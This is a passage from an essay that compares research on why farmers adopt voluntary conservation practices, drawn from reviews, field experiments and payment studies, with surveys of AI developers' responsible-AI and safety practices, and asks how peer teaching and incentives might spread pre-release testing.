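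*A meta-analysis of agricultural conservation intentions, behaviors, and practices* (Lu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2022) covers the same 35 years and separates what farmers said they intended to do from what they did. Attitudes predicted both, but experience with conservation practices predicted only what farmers did, so a researcher who asked only about intentions would have missed it. Some predictors depended on the type of practice. Seeing oneself as a steward of the land mattered more for permanent practices than for those that are part of routine work, and the characteristics of the farm mattered more for looking after soil than for managing fertiliser or livestock. Larger farms, vulnerable land, information-seeking and a good opinion of the practice predicted adoption of nearly every type.

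Wauters and Mathijs (2014), in *The adoption of farm level soil conservation practices in developed countries*, were much more pessimistic. They analysed 69 studies published since 1980 and found almost no universal patterns. The effects of the classic variables shrank towards zero as they pooled more evidence, and they called the results "disappointing" for anyone designing a national policy. They partly blamed poor research methods. An earlier review, *Farmers' adoption of conservation agriculture* (2006), also found few if any consistent influences, with social ties as the one possible exception.

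The reviews disagree partly about what counts as a pattern. The effect of farm size is in the expected direction in 64% of estimates but statistically insignificant in 71% of tests, so farm size can be cited as evidence for or against a pattern. The three more optimistic reviews also share authors and draw on many of the same studies, so they aren't independent confirmations. A reasonable reading is that these factors slightly change the likelihood of adoption across thousands of farms, but an adviser couldn't use them to predict which individual farmers will plant a cover crop.

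### What AI developers know and what their employers support

For AI, the nearest equivalent to these reviews is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). It covers 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI at companies. "Responsible AI" is a broader term than safety and includes fairness, privacy and the ability to explain a model's decisions. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Researchers used surveys in 28 studies and workshops in 26, and only two studies included a controlled experiment.

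This literature has many explanations in people's own words but few numbers to tally in a vote count, roughly the reverse of the farm research.

The clearest trend is growing awareness. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Participants in later studies usually knew the terms and could say why they mattered. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Repeat interviews are better evidence than a comparison of two different samples, but the participants were describing a change in the attitudes around them, not necessarily in their own work.

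More than 120 of the 161 studies report that practitioners lack the expertise or training this work requires, and a similar number report that companies give it lower priority than building and launching products. According to Deng and colleagues, managers often resist proposed steps that cost money or delay a launch.

Startups seem to find it harder to adopt such practices than large technology companies do. In one of six studies that the review cites, people at small firms and startups agreed that they ought to check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left them little room to do so. The finding fits the theory, but it comes mainly from interviews, and large companies with dedicated ethics teams set a high standard for comparison. Most of the 161 studies concern models that classify or predict, and Deng and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to generative AI.

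Being large can also make a company less likely to act. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers, the people who decide what a software team builds and when it ships. Some, usually at larger companies, did nothing about responsible AI because they assumed that another team had already dealt with it. A founder with four employees is unlikely to make that mistake, since everyone in a company that small knows whether a test has been run, even if nobody is available to run it.

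### The gap between concern and action

In a survey by Gao and colleagues, 86 developers rated the importance of eight safety concerns on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 4.21 to 4.56. They also rated how much effort they put into various practices, from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 (a critical task). Ensuring data quality scored 3.25 and following security practices 3.24. Documentation scored 2.93, and collecting users' feedback about safety scored lowest, at 2.86. About 13% of respondents never collected such feedback.

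The two scales differ, so subtracting one score from the other is meaningless. The order of the practices is more informative. Good data and good security improve the developer's own product. Documentation largely helps other people, and feedback can bring in complaints that someone has to deal with. The weakest practices are thus roughly the ones we would expect from the spillover argument, though the differences are small.

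Gao and colleagues also sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database by the kind of failure involved. Unreliable models featured in 50% of them and harmful or biased output in 32%. Irresponsible or unintended use, such as a company letting software decide on layoffs without human review, featured in 31%, yet developers had rated it the least important of the eight concerns. This is only weak evidence of a blind spot, because the concern still scored 4.21 out of 5, the respondents had not necessarily built any of the systems in the database, and the database mostly records harm that outsiders can see.

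Smith and colleagues asked 303 people in product roles simpler questions, and about 80% said they had taken at least one step towards using generative AI responsibly.

| Step | Respondents who reported it |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 47% |
| Taking a course in responsible AI | 43% |
| Asking about a model's data or limits | 38% |
| Documenting data or models, or similar steps | 31% |
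| Testing for bias | 30% |
| Auditing AI tools | 25% |
| Attacking the system to find weaknesses | 14% |
| None | 20% |

Respondents generally reported cheap steps that one person can take alone more often than steps that need a team and a budget, as one would expect if cost matters. But the respondents worked in manufacturing, retail and finance as well as technology, and some only used AI tools in their jobs. The 14% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of AI developers who attack their own models before release.

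Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American startups for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. Several hoped to build their ethical values into their product eventually but had made little progress. Others had already done so, for instance by designing their models to work equally well for different demographic groups.

### Staff, time and knowing what to do

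Developers complain about a lack of resources, but more about staff than money. Gao and colleagues asked how far respondents agreed that each of 11 obstacles was a real challenge, again on a scale from 1 to 5. Lack of staff and poor documentation of the models and datasets that developers build on tied for the highest score, 4.26. Lack of money and time scored second lowest, at 4.00. The idea that safety measures make a model perform worse scored lowest, at 3.72.

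These scores are close together, and a questionnaire that lists only problems makes it easy for people to agree with all of them. Lack of staff is partly lack of money, since a richer company could hire someone. One interviewee at a small firm said "we don't have a big budget". Still, more respondents agreed that lack of staff was a problem (83%) than lack of money and time (74%). Several interviewees also didn't know what good practice would look like. One said there was no metric to show whether a model is safe enough, and another said developers had not agreed on how to monitor a model after launch.

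Product managers had the same complaint. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what responsibility means was a challenge for them or their team, compared with 46% for a lack of resources or tools, 39% for training and 37% for incentives. The 77% figure may be unreliable, because 27% of the same respondents ticked "none" when asked about challenges. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so either some people ticked both answers or one figure is wrong.

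This kind of uncertainty is itself a burden, because a manager who doesn't know how much testing is enough can't estimate how long it will take or defend a delay to a boss who wants to ship. A clear standard or a ready-made set of tests might help such a company more than a grant would.

Safety practices are also more common at companies with their own rules. Smith and colleagues found that, allowing for industry and company size, the odds of each practice were roughly two to four times as high where leaders had made a commitment. They were between 2 and 14 times as high where there was a written policy on generative AI, with the highest figure for attacking the system to find weaknesses. Multiplying the odds by 14 raises the likelihood by less than that. If 5% of teams without a policy ran such attacks, 14 times the odds would mean that about 42% of teams with a policy did, or about 8.5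 times the share. Causation could also run the other way, since a company that already tests its systems has more reason to write a policy.

Two interviews in the study by Gao and colleagues suggest that company rules can affect how developers protect data, independently of company size. A developer on a small team relied on a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would not leave the office. Another developer's company policy required encrypting datasets before transferring them. The paper presents this as a contrast between a small and a large company, but its table of participants lists both companies as small.

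### Startups that paid for their principles

The most detailed survey of startups, reported in *Ethical AI development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), ran from January to March 2021, before the chatbot boom. It covered AI startups around the world, almost half of which had fewer than 11 employees, and found that 58% had a set of ethical AI principles. Such documents typically deal with biased data and unfair results, and writing one takes few resources.

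The survey also covered what firms had given up because of their principles. Of the 160 firms in the main analysis, 23% had turned down business, 21% had stopped using some training data and 7% had dismissed an employee. Somewhat more than half of the firms with principles had done at least one of these. Some of the rest may have had no occasion to, since the average startup in the survey was only four years old.

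About 75% of startups with more than 50 employees had principles, against 60% of the rest. (Both figures are above the overall 58%, so they must come from a different set of firms.) Larger startups were also more likely to have dropped data or dismissed someone. But in the fuller statistical analysis, having fewer than 11 employees made no detectable difference to whether a firm had principles.

A startup's business relationships were a better predictor. Startups that shared data with a large technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and also more likely to have given something up to follow them. Those that had already worked to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, were 24 points more likely to have principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped training data. The link with dropping data may be partly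 circular, because Bessen and colleagues counted deleting data to comply with the GDPR as one sign of experience with the law. Neither factor explains much, since each of the two models accounted for only about 3% of the variation between firms.

In a later version of the survey, with 376 responses, 59% of startups had principles, nearly the same share as before. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) again found that startups with ties to technology firms were more likely to have principles. It also found that later funding from investors was linked to costly steps, such as dropping data or turning down business, but not to having principles. Investors may give little weight to stated principles and reward startups that act on them. It is at least as likely that promising startups can afford to refuse a customer and would have raised the money anyway.

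### Customers, investors and regulators

Investors and clients don't always reward careful development, and sometimes they penalize it. The founders Winecoff and Watkins interviewed often wanted to test their models rigorously, but many of their investors and clients couldn't judge the results. One founder said that people wanted to see an accuracy of 90% or more and didn't think about what the number measured. If a model's top three guesses didn't include the right answer often enough, the company could report on its top five instead. Another founder had used varied data so that the model would work for more people. The model's scores then looked worse than those of competitors with narrower data, and the company lost credibility.

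Customers with clear demands can encourage developers to adopt voluntary safety practices. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies gave more support to work on explaining a model's decisions once customers asked for it. One developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues masked personal data before training models for banks, whose customers care a lot about privacy. Founders can also choose whose demands to accept. Some founders in Winecoff and Watkins's study avoided venture capital because they expected investors to push for hype and fast growth, and one startup had refused client requests it was not comfortable with.

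Respondents often cite regulation as a reason to act, even before it applies. Deng and colleagues found that employees use the risk of future rules to persuade their managers, and that the prospect of scrutiny leads companies to write policies and hire people. Developers in Europe were more aware of these issues than those elsewhere, and often attributed this to the GDPR.

Small firms' reactions depend on the rule. Most of the founders in the study by Winecoff and Watkins supported privacy law, and some followed strict practices before they had to, although one was staying out of stricter markets for now. They disliked the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medical AI, which they found expensive and unpredictable. One company gave up a product that its founder thought could save lives, partly because of the cost of approval. Others looked for loopholes. But one founder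 noted that customers trusted the agency's approval more than statistics.

The farm surveys provide little evidence here. Of 45 results on whether adoption was linked to legal or institutional arrangements already covering the land, 16 were significantly positive and 7 negative. This suggests a positive link, but the difference was not statistically significant in a sign test. Farmers' opinions of government regulation usually showed no link with adoption.

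### Cost, awareness and size compared

Neither farm research nor AI research has shown that perceived cost keeps people from adopting voluntary practices, though it seems likely. Farm researchers can compare people who adopted a practice with people who didn't, but they have seldom asked either group how costly it seemed. AI researchers often ask about obstacles, but they rarely check whether the developers who report the most obstacles also adopt the fewest practices. Gao and colleagues, for example, report how many respondents felt short of staff, but not whether those respondents tested their models less. Experiments with payments and free help give a better answer for farms.

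The evidence on awareness is more consistent between the two fields. Farmers who know about a specific practice are more likely to adopt it, but those who know about the harm that farming does are hardly more likely to adopt such practices. AI developers have become much more aware of the issues in general, but still report that they lack the skills and support to act. If developers resemble farmers, another report on the dangers of AI will change little at a small lab, and taking an hour to show its engineers how to run one particular test might change more. AI researchers could check this by asking developers what they know about individual practices, but most of their questions are about general awareness.

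In both farming and AI, larger operators adopt somewhat more voluntary practices, but the link is weaker than the theories suggest. Among farms it is consistent but modest. In AI, interviewees describe a large gap between startups and big companies, while the startup survey shows only a small one between larger and smaller startups. Both findings can be true, because a startup with 60 employees may be much more like one with six than like Google. Bigger farms also tend to have more income, and bigger startups more contacts, so it is hard to tell from a survey whether size or one of these other factors explains the difference.

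### Who answers, and how truthfully

Almost all of this evidence comes from asking people at a single moment, which makes cause hard to establish. A farmer who has planted cover crops for ten years will probably speak well of them, so a good opinion may result from adoption rather than cause it. In *An analysis of conservation practice adoption studies in agricultural human-natural systems*, Yoder, Ward and colleagues (2019) point out that few researchers follow farmers over time or measure whether the practices improve the environment. Weak methods can also hide a real effect. *Assessing intervention effectiveness at promoting voluntary conservation practice adoption in agrienvironments* found a benefit from payments only after excluding the weaker studies.

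People may also describe their own practices too favorably. Someone who has just rated safety as extremely important will find it awkward to admit that they never test for it. Paid panels can also include people who lack the experience they claim. Gao and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, and rejected 42 of 128 because their experience or their account of a project didn't hold up. Smith and colleagues also used Prolific and relied on respondents' own descriptions of their jobs.

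Few of the AI developers invited to take part in these studies did so. To find interviewees, Gao and colleagues wrote to 667 users of Hugging Face, first to individuals with PRO accounts and then to members of companies and non-profits, giving priority to the larger organizations. Seventeen booked an interview, a response rate of 2.55%, and 13 turned up. The researchers found the other five interviewees through their own contacts. The response rate was 6% for the survey by Bessen and colleagues and 8% for the later one by Impink. In farming, about a quarter of the studies that Prokopy and colleagues reviewed did not explain how they chose their sample.

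Founders who care about ethics are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, so the startups that replied may not be typical. Bessen and colleagues corrected for the age and location of the firms that replied, but they could not correct for how much the founders cared about ethics. Of the 3,790 startups they contacted, they found 93 with ethical principles, or about 2.5%. The true share is surely higher than that, and quite possibly lower than 58%.

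## Field experiments on advisers and peers in farming

Surveys leave it unclear whether advice leads farmers to adopt a practice or whether keen farmers seek out advice. Field experiments can separate the two by randomly choosing which villages or farmers get an adviser or a training course, then later comparing them with the rest. Because the choice is random, both groups should contain a similar share of keen farmers. Most of these experiments took place on small farms in Africa and India, and most concern practices meant to increase the farmer's own harvest.

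### Training and visit

From the 1970s, many developing countries ran their advisory services on a system called training and visit. Extension agents attended regular training and then taught in the fields of a few selected farmers. Governments expected those farmers to pass the lessons on.

Economists still dispute how much the system achieved. When a country sends agents everywhere, it has no comparable villages without them, so a rise in yields could come from the agents, better seed or good weather. J-PAL (2018), a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty, reported that farmers in many places made little use of either training and visit or farmer field schools, which teach newer methods to groups of farmers. Developing countries employ as many as 400,000 extension workers (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2014, *Social Learning and Communication*), yet few farmers in sub-Saharan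 Africa use modern seed.

Many farmers never received any advice, so this record doesn't show that advice fails. In Malawi, 56% of extension posts were vacant in 2009, and agents in the villages that BenYishay and Mobarak studied were each responsible for an average of 2,450 households. In an earlier census, only 18% of Malawian farmers reported taking part in any extension activity.

### Who should carry the message

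The shortage of agents led BenYishay and Mobarak to test whether farmers could do part of the teaching. They worked with Malawi's agriculture ministry in 168 villages. In dry districts the ministry promoted pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water, instead of on ridges. In wetter districts it promoted a type of compost made from crop residue after the harvest. Hardly anyone used either practice at the start, and 85% of the farmers who didn't use pit planting said the main reason was lack of information.

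In some villages, the extension agent taught the practice alone. In others, the agent trained one lead farmer to teach the rest, usually someone with more education and land than most. In a third group, the agent trained five peer farmers, whom a village meeting had nominated as ordinary members. Another 48 comparison villages had no teacher.

Half of the teachers could also earn a reward if the other villagers learned. The reward was a bicycle for an agent, a large bag of fertiliser for a lead farmer, and a package of legume seed for each peer, at a total cost of about $80 per village. The first-year reward required the villagers' average test score to rise by 20 percentage points, and the second-year reward required the share of villagers using the practice to rise by 20 points.

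After two years, about 1% of farmers in the comparison villages used pit planting. The table shows how much higher the share was elsewhere.

| Teacher | Without a reward | With a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extension agent | 2.2 points | 5.5 points |
| One lead farmer | About zero | 6.3 points |
| Five peer farmers | 1.7 points, too few to rule out chance | 10.2 points |

The pattern for compost was similar. Without rewards, no type of teacher made a detectable difference. When teachers were rewarded, adoption was 26 points higher in the peers' villages, 19 in the agents' and 14 in the lead farmers'. J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, which cites a later paper on the trial, gives different figures for pit planting: 14 points for rewarded peers, 7 for rewarded lead farmers and no increase for rewarded agents. Rewarded peers did best in both sets of figures.

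Without a reward, peer farmers barely learned the practice themselves. BenYishay and Mobarak found that they scored about the same on a test as untrained farmers whom meetings in other villages had nominated in the same way. The offer of some seed roughly doubled the peers' scores and more than doubled the share of households who said the peers had held a demonstration or training session, to 75%. Villagers rated the rewarded peers as more honest and knowledgeable, even though those peers were earning something for the advice.

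Rewarded peers may have done better than rewarded lead farmers because their farms were more like their neighbours', even though villagers trusted lead farmers more and talked to them more often. 43% of villagers thought the average peer's farm was similar in size to their own, against 34% for the lead farmer, and the peers whose farms most resembled their neighbours' were the most persuasive. Having five teachers instead of one could also have helped. But adoption was still 23 points higher with rewarded peers than with rewarded lead farmers when BenYishay and Mobarak compared only villages with a similar number of teachers per household.

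They explain these results with a model in which a farmer earns a known profit, q, from the old method. The new method earns at most 1, and less if the farmer applies it wrongly. After hearing from a teacher, the farmer expects to earn:

expected profit = 1 − 1 / (1/σ² + ρ²/d²)

Here σ² is the farmer's uncertainty before getting any advice, ρ is the precision of the teacher's message, which takes effort to increase, and d is how much the teacher's situation differs from the farmer's. The farmer switches to the new method if its expected profit is above q. Suppose q is 0.6 and σ² is 1. If ρ and d are both 1, the farmer expects 0.5 and keeps the old method. Halving d or doubling ρ raises the expected profit to 0.8, so the farmer switches. A similar teacher can therefore persuade people with less effort. But if the teacher makes no effort, ρ is zero and similarity makes no difference, which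 is roughly what happened with the unrewarded peers.

An experiment in Mozambique also suggests that training the farmers who teach others is not enough to spread a technique. In *Seeing is believing?*, Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu (2017) studied villages that each already had a contact farmer, whose job was to learn from extension agents and teach other farmers. The researchers randomly chose villages whose contact farmers would also attend a three-day course on a new technique. These contact farmers became much more likely to use the technique, but their example had little effect on other farmers.

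*Seeing is Believing? Evidence from a Demonstration Plot Experiment in Mozambique* reports a more hopeful preliminary finding for women, who had traditionally had less access to advice. Having a female contact farmer increased the number of soil-protecting techniques that women adopted by 10%. This fits the Malawian finding on similarity, although men also said they had learned from the female contact farmers.

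Shopkeepers who sell seed and fertiliser need no special reward for teaching, since they profit when a customer adopts. VoxDev's *Extension services*, a digest of development research, reports that these small suppliers can increase adoption by over 50% more than conventional extension does. But like the hybrid corn salesmen in Iowa, they have little reason to promote practices that don't use their products.

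### How many neighbours must adopt first

A farmer who hears about a new practice from one friend may try it, or may wait until a second friend confirms that it works. Researchers call the spread simple contagion if one informed contact is enough to persuade someone to try the practice, and complex contagion if it takes two or more. The difference affects whom an adviser should train.

In a hypothetical village of five farmers, Anna talks about farming with Ben and Carl. Ben and Carl also talk with each other, and both talk with Dora. Eve talks only with Dora. An extension agent has time to train two of the five.

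| Whom the agent trains | If one informed friend is enough | If it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Eve | Ben, Carl and Dora all learn in the first season | Nobody else ever learns |
| Ben and Carl | Anna and Dora learn in the first season, Eve in the second | Anna and Dora learn in the first season, Eve never does |

Under simple contagion, the agent should spread the training out, and a poor choice of trainees only delays adoption. Under complex contagion, training Anna and Eve is useless because no one in the village knows both of them. The agent should instead train two well-connected people with friends in common.

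Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, tested this in 200 other Malawian villages, again with pit planting. They first mapped each village's network by asking people in more than 80% of households whom they consulted about farming. Extension agents then trained two farmers per village. In a quarter of the villages, the agents chose the two as they normally would. In the rest, a computer simulation chose the best pair on one of three assumptions: that one informed contact is enough, that people need two, or that they need two and mostly talk to those who live nearby. When the simulation assumed that people need two contacts, it usually chose two central farmers. When it assumed that one is enough, it chose one central farmer and one on the edge of the network. The pairs chosen by location lived near many other households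 but were not well connected.

| How the two farmers were chosen | Villages where anyone else had adopted by year 3 | Other farmers using pit planting in year 2 | In year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the extension agent | 54% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Assuming one contact is enough | 73% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Assuming people need two contacts | 85% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| By location, assuming people need two | 73% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

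Choosing two central farmers made the practice much more likely to spread at all. The effect on the share of farmers using it is less certain. By the third year, when the data covered only 141 villages, the differences in the last column could have been due to chance.

The results look more like complex than simple contagion. The simulation of simple contagion, in which one contact is enough, predicted that someone else would adopt by the second year in 85% of the villages where agents chose which farmers to train, but the actual figure was 42%. Where the agents trained two central farmers, the simulation of complex contagion predicted 70%, and the actual figure was about 67%.

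Beaman and colleagues also compared individual farmers who had two friends trained by the agents with farmers whose friends held the same network positions but were untrained. In the second year, having two trained friends raised the chance of adopting by 3.9 percentage points from a base of 4.4%, while having one raised it by 1.2 points. The gap suggests complex contagion, but it is too small to rule out chance.

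A farmer can have good reason to need several informed contacts. Learning takes time and asking questions can be embarrassing, so he may not ask if he expects to hear too little to change his mind. In the model that Beaman and colleagues use, people need more informed contacts when they expect less benefit from the practice, or when one person's experience is weak evidence of whether it works.

The trained farmers in this experiment earned nothing for teaching. They could get a gift worth $8 for using pit planting themselves in the first year, and 30% of them used it that year. The practice still spread to some extent in most villages, so a reward for teaching is not always necessary if the people who know about a practice are central in their social network. Finding those people was expensive, and Beaman and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept. They suggest cheaper ways,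 such as asking villagers who is good at spreading news.

Which farmers the agents trained also mattered only where pit planting was suitable. The ministry recommends it for flat land, where the pits take less work to dig. Farmers with flat land were more likely to adopt if the agents had trained two central farmers, but farmers with only sloping land were not.

### What farmers learn from each other's results

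Neighbours may do the same thing because one learned from the other, or because they have similar soil, weather and prices. To tell these apart, Conley and Udry (2010), in *Learning about a New Technology*, recorded whom pineapple growers in Ghana talked to about farming, and examined what growers did after one of those contacts had done unexpectedly well. Growers moved their own use of inputs towards what the successful contact had used. Less experienced growers reacted more, as one would expect if they had more to learn. Conley and Udry found no such effect with a crop that growers already understood.

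Conley and Udry observed the growers rather than running an experiment, so some unmeasured event could have affected both neighbours. But shared conditions alone would not easily explain why growers followed contacts who had surprising success, or why they did so only with the new crop. The study also suggests that farmers learn from results they can see, so a contact who used more fertiliser without earning more would have given them little reason to change.

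Farmers who can learn from a neighbour may also delay adoption, because they can let the neighbour take the risk. *Can differences in individual learning explain patterns of technology adoption?*, a study of hybrid rice in India, describes earlier research in which Indian farmers with richer neighbours tended to wait and watch those neighbours experiment. In Mozambique, farmers were more likely to adopt a crop if a few friends and relatives had done so, but less likely if many had. The researchers took this as a sign that farmers were holding back to learn more at no cost.

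Knowledge doesn't always reach the neighbours. *Chat Over Coffee?* (Duflo, Keniston and colleagues, 2026) studied a course that TechnoServe, a non-profit, ran for coffee growers in Rwanda. The course had eleven monthly sessions and six more the next year, all on a working coffee plot. In 27 villages, 1,594 growers signed up, and a lottery gave places to 25%, 50% or 75% of them, depending on the village.

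The growers who took the course learned a lot but changed their practices much less. Compared with applicants in the same village who missed out, they scored 1.24 standard deviations higher on knowledge and 0.32 higher on the practices they said they used. When inspectors examined the trees, the difference in practices was only 0.02. If scores follow a bell curve, the course moved a typical grower ahead of 89% of the applicants who missed out in knowledge, 63% in reported practice and 51% in inspected practice. The gap between reported and inspected practice suggests that surveys based on self-reports may overstate what people do.

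Growers who did not get a place on the course showed no sign of learning from friends who took it. Those with more such friends used less fertiliser, mulch and labour, and followed fewer of the recommended practices. Almost all the new friendships that the course produced were between people in the same training group. Duflo and colleagues think that these people began to share labour and mulch with each other, leaving less for everyone else. Among growers without a place, yields were 27% lower in villages where 75% of applicants had one than in villages where 25% did. With so few villages, chance could explain some of this difference, but other measures, including wages, are consistent with the same explanation.

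A simple comparison of neighbours can therefore mislead. Growers who took the course had yields 6.1% higher than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it seems to come from losses among the untrained rather than gains among the trained. The two Malawian experiments are less exposed to this problem because they compared whole villages.

### Advice by phone

A phone service can reach farmers whom extension agents never visit, and can do so every season. Cole and Fernando (2020), in *‘Mobile’izing Agricultural Advice*, studied a voice-based service for cotton farmers in India over two years. The trial covered 1,200 farmers in 40 villages, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone-Based Extension Services and Agricultural Advice for Cotton Farmers in Gujarat*. Farmers trusted the service, relied less on their old sources of advice and used more of the inputs it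 recommended. But the study found no systematic evidence that yields or profits rose.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cole and Fernando (2016) reported that yields rose by 28% for cumin, and by 8.6% for cotton among farmers who also received reminders. They also found that farmers outside the programme changed their practices if they had more friends in it. The yield gains do not appear in the final version, but the change in what farmers did appears in both. So the trial is fairly good evidence that regular phone advice can change behaviour, but poor evidence that it left farmers better off.

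Farmers were willing to pay less for the service than it cost to run during the trial, but probably more than it would cost at a larger scale. This matters to the provider because a service that depends on a grant may stop when the grant ends.

Reviews of several trials give qualified support to the use of phones. J-PAL's 2018 review covered 12 randomised evaluations and recommended technology that gives farmers timely advice tailored to their situation. Its successor, *Improving agricultural information and extension services to increase small-scale farmer productivity* (2023), also found that rewarding trainers and using social learning could improve extension. These conclusions are about advice in general, but buying a familiar input after a text message reminder takes a farmer much less effort than learning to dig pits on a course.

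### Which conditions AI developers meet

The farm trials suggest that advice works best when it comes from someone in a similar position who has a reason to teach, when the results are visible, and when people hear it more than once. Small AI developers meet some of these conditions better than they meet others.

Smaller AI developers could learn from many others in a similar position. The safety team at a frontier lab is more like a lead farmer, in that other developers respect it, but it has staff and computing power that a five-person startup can't match. A startup may learn more from another small company that fine-tunes the same model. Many developers build on the Qwen family, so a test that one of them writes for a Qwen model will probably run on many of the others' models with few changes.

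These potential teachers have little reason to teach. An engineer who spends a day showing another company how to test its model loses a day's work, and the other company may be a competitor. Some developers gain a reputation by publishing a popular safety tool, but that reputation depends on people noticing the tool, not on using it properly. The rewards in Malawi depended on what other people learned and did. A funder could copy this by paying a developer for each similar company that runs a test on its next release, after checking the logs.

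The results of safety practices are harder to see, since nobody observes an incident that a test prevented, but developers can easily see each other's benchmark scores, customers and funding. If they copy surprisingly successful competitors, as the pineapple growers did, they may copy whatever seems to bring in money. Anyone who saw the founder in Winecoff and Watkins's interviews lose credibility for using more varied data would have learned the wrong lesson about safety.

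Repeated contact is easy for developers, many of whom can talk online every day, but it is harder to get several people in the same circle to know the same practice. Pre-release testing brings the developer an uncertain benefit, and one company's clean record is weak evidence of whether its tests work. In the model used by Beaman and colleagues, both the uncertain benefit and the weak evidence increase the number of informed contacts that people need. A workshop that trains one engineer from each of 50 unconnected startups could therefore achieve less than one that trains several engineers from companies that already talk to each other. Nobody has shown that safety practices spread among developers in this way, but an organiser could test it by varying whom they invite.

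Even where all these conditions hold, the farm trials probably overstate what advice can do for practices that mainly protect other people. In the experiment by Beaman and colleagues, pit planting raised yields by 44% among the farmers whom agents trained, but after three years only about 11% of the other farmers used it, even in the villages where it spread best. Developers rarely get a benefit close to that 44% gain from testing a model before release.

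The model from Malawi shows why better teaching can't always make up for this. A perfectly clear explanation raises the farmer's expected profit from the new practice to its maximum of 1, above the 0.6 from the old method. If the new practice could never earn its user more than 0.5, the same explanation would only confirm that the farmer was right to refuse. None of the trials above tested advice alone on a practice whose benefits go mostly to strangers. Using fewer antibiotics on livestock comes closer, since it slows the spread of resistant bacteria to other farms and to people. But the support for peer learning in *Behaviour change interventions for responsible antimicrobial use on farms* comes from a survey of opinions about what would work, not from measurements of what farmers did. Of those who responded, 23 (77%) rated peer learning a high or essential priority.

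Digging thousands of pits by hand is hard work, so low adoption of pit planting doesn't mean that every AI practice will do as badly. Switching on a filter that a model supplier already provides may take an afternoon. Advice is more likely to work for practices like that, where a developer who cares somewhat about other people may only need someone to explain how to do it.

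## Evidence on payments, rebates and free help for farmers

Advice can't make an unprofitable practice profitable, so governments also offer farmers money. The US Department of Agriculture spent more than $6 billion on voluntary conservation payments in 2013, according to *Additionality in U.S. Agricultural Conservation and Regulatory Offset Programs* (Claassen, Horowitz and colleagues, 2014). The department's Environmental Quality Incentives Program typically covers half the cost of building something permanent, such as a terrace. It pays for changes in routine, such as ploughing less, by the acre for about three years.

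### Paying for what farmers would have done anyway

Suppose a government pays 100 farmers $1,000 each to plant cover crops, and 40 of them would have planted cover crops without the money. The payments changed only 60 decisions. Additionality, the share of paid-for adoption that would not have happened without the payment, is therefore 60%. The government spent $100,000, so each extra adopter cost it $1,667:

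cost per extra adopter = payment per adopter / additionality

With additionality of 90%, the cost would be $1,111. With 20%, it would be $5,000.

It is hard to tell how many of the 100 would have adopted the practice without the payment. Simply comparing paid farmers with unpaid ones overstates the payment's effect, because the two groups differ from the start. A payment usually covers only part of the cost, so it attracts farmers who already expect some benefit from the practice, and many of them would have adopted it at their own expense.

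Matching studies try to correct for this by comparing each paid farm mainly with unpaid farms that had a similar probability of receiving a payment. Researchers estimate this probability, called a propensity score, from facts such as farm size, slope, income and education. In the 2014 study, all the paid farms in the comparison had buffers, which are strips of plants that filter the water running off a field. So did 15% of all unpaid farms and 20% of the unpaid farms that resembled the paid ones. Claassen and colleagues therefore put additionality at 80%, rather than the 85% they would have reported without matching.

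### Results for each practice

Mezzatesta, Newburn and Woodward (2013), in *Additionality and the Adoption of Farm Conservation Practices*, applied this method to six practices in Ohio. They used a 2009 survey of farmers in 25 counties. About 770 of 2,000 farmers replied. Claassen, Duquette and Smith (2018), in *Additionality in U.S. Agricultural Conservation Programs*, used national survey data, like the 2014 study.

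| Practice | Ohio, 2013 | US, 2014 | US, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning cropland into hayfield | 93% | – | – |
| Cover crops | 91% | – | – |
| Filter strips (grass along a stream) | 89% | 80% for all buffers | Over 95%, including other streamside buffers |
| Grid sampling (testing soil at many points in a field) | 66% | – | – |
| Grass waterways (grassed channels for runoff) | 65% | 80% for all buffers | – |
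| Terraces and similar structures | – | 82% | – |
| Conservation tillage (little or no ploughing) | 19% | 56% | Under 50% |
| Nutrient management | – | 88% for having a written plan | Varied by practice and crop |

The Ohio figures for grid sampling and grass waterways come from a presentation of nearly final results. Small differences between the columns mean little, because the Ohio study measured additionality by area of land, while the 2014 study measured it by whether farms used a practice at all.

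The difference between conservation tillage and the other practices is much too large to dismiss in this way. In the Ohio presentation, Mezzatesta and colleagues estimated that 86% of the farmers paid for conservation tillage would have used it anyway. The payments led these farmers to extend it to only another 6.5% of their land, on average. The remaining 14% were new to the practice and used it on 74.5% of their land. The average gain was therefore:

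0.14 × 74.5% + 0.86 × 6.5% = 16% of a farm's land

Paid farmers used conservation tillage on 77.9% of their land, and about a fifth of that (16 percentage points) was additional. Additionality was much higher for cover crops because 87% of the paid farmers were new to the practice.

Farmers' own returns explain most of this pattern. Ploughing less saves fuel and labour, and on many farms it doesn't reduce the harvest. Only 10% of the farmers who reported using conservation tillage in the 2014 study had received a payment for it. A filter strip takes land out of production and catches soil and fertiliser after they have left the crop, so most of the benefit goes to people downstream. *The Effect of Conservation Payments on Farmer Adoption Varies Across Conservation Practices* (Claassen and Smith, 2018) gives the same explanation for the national results.

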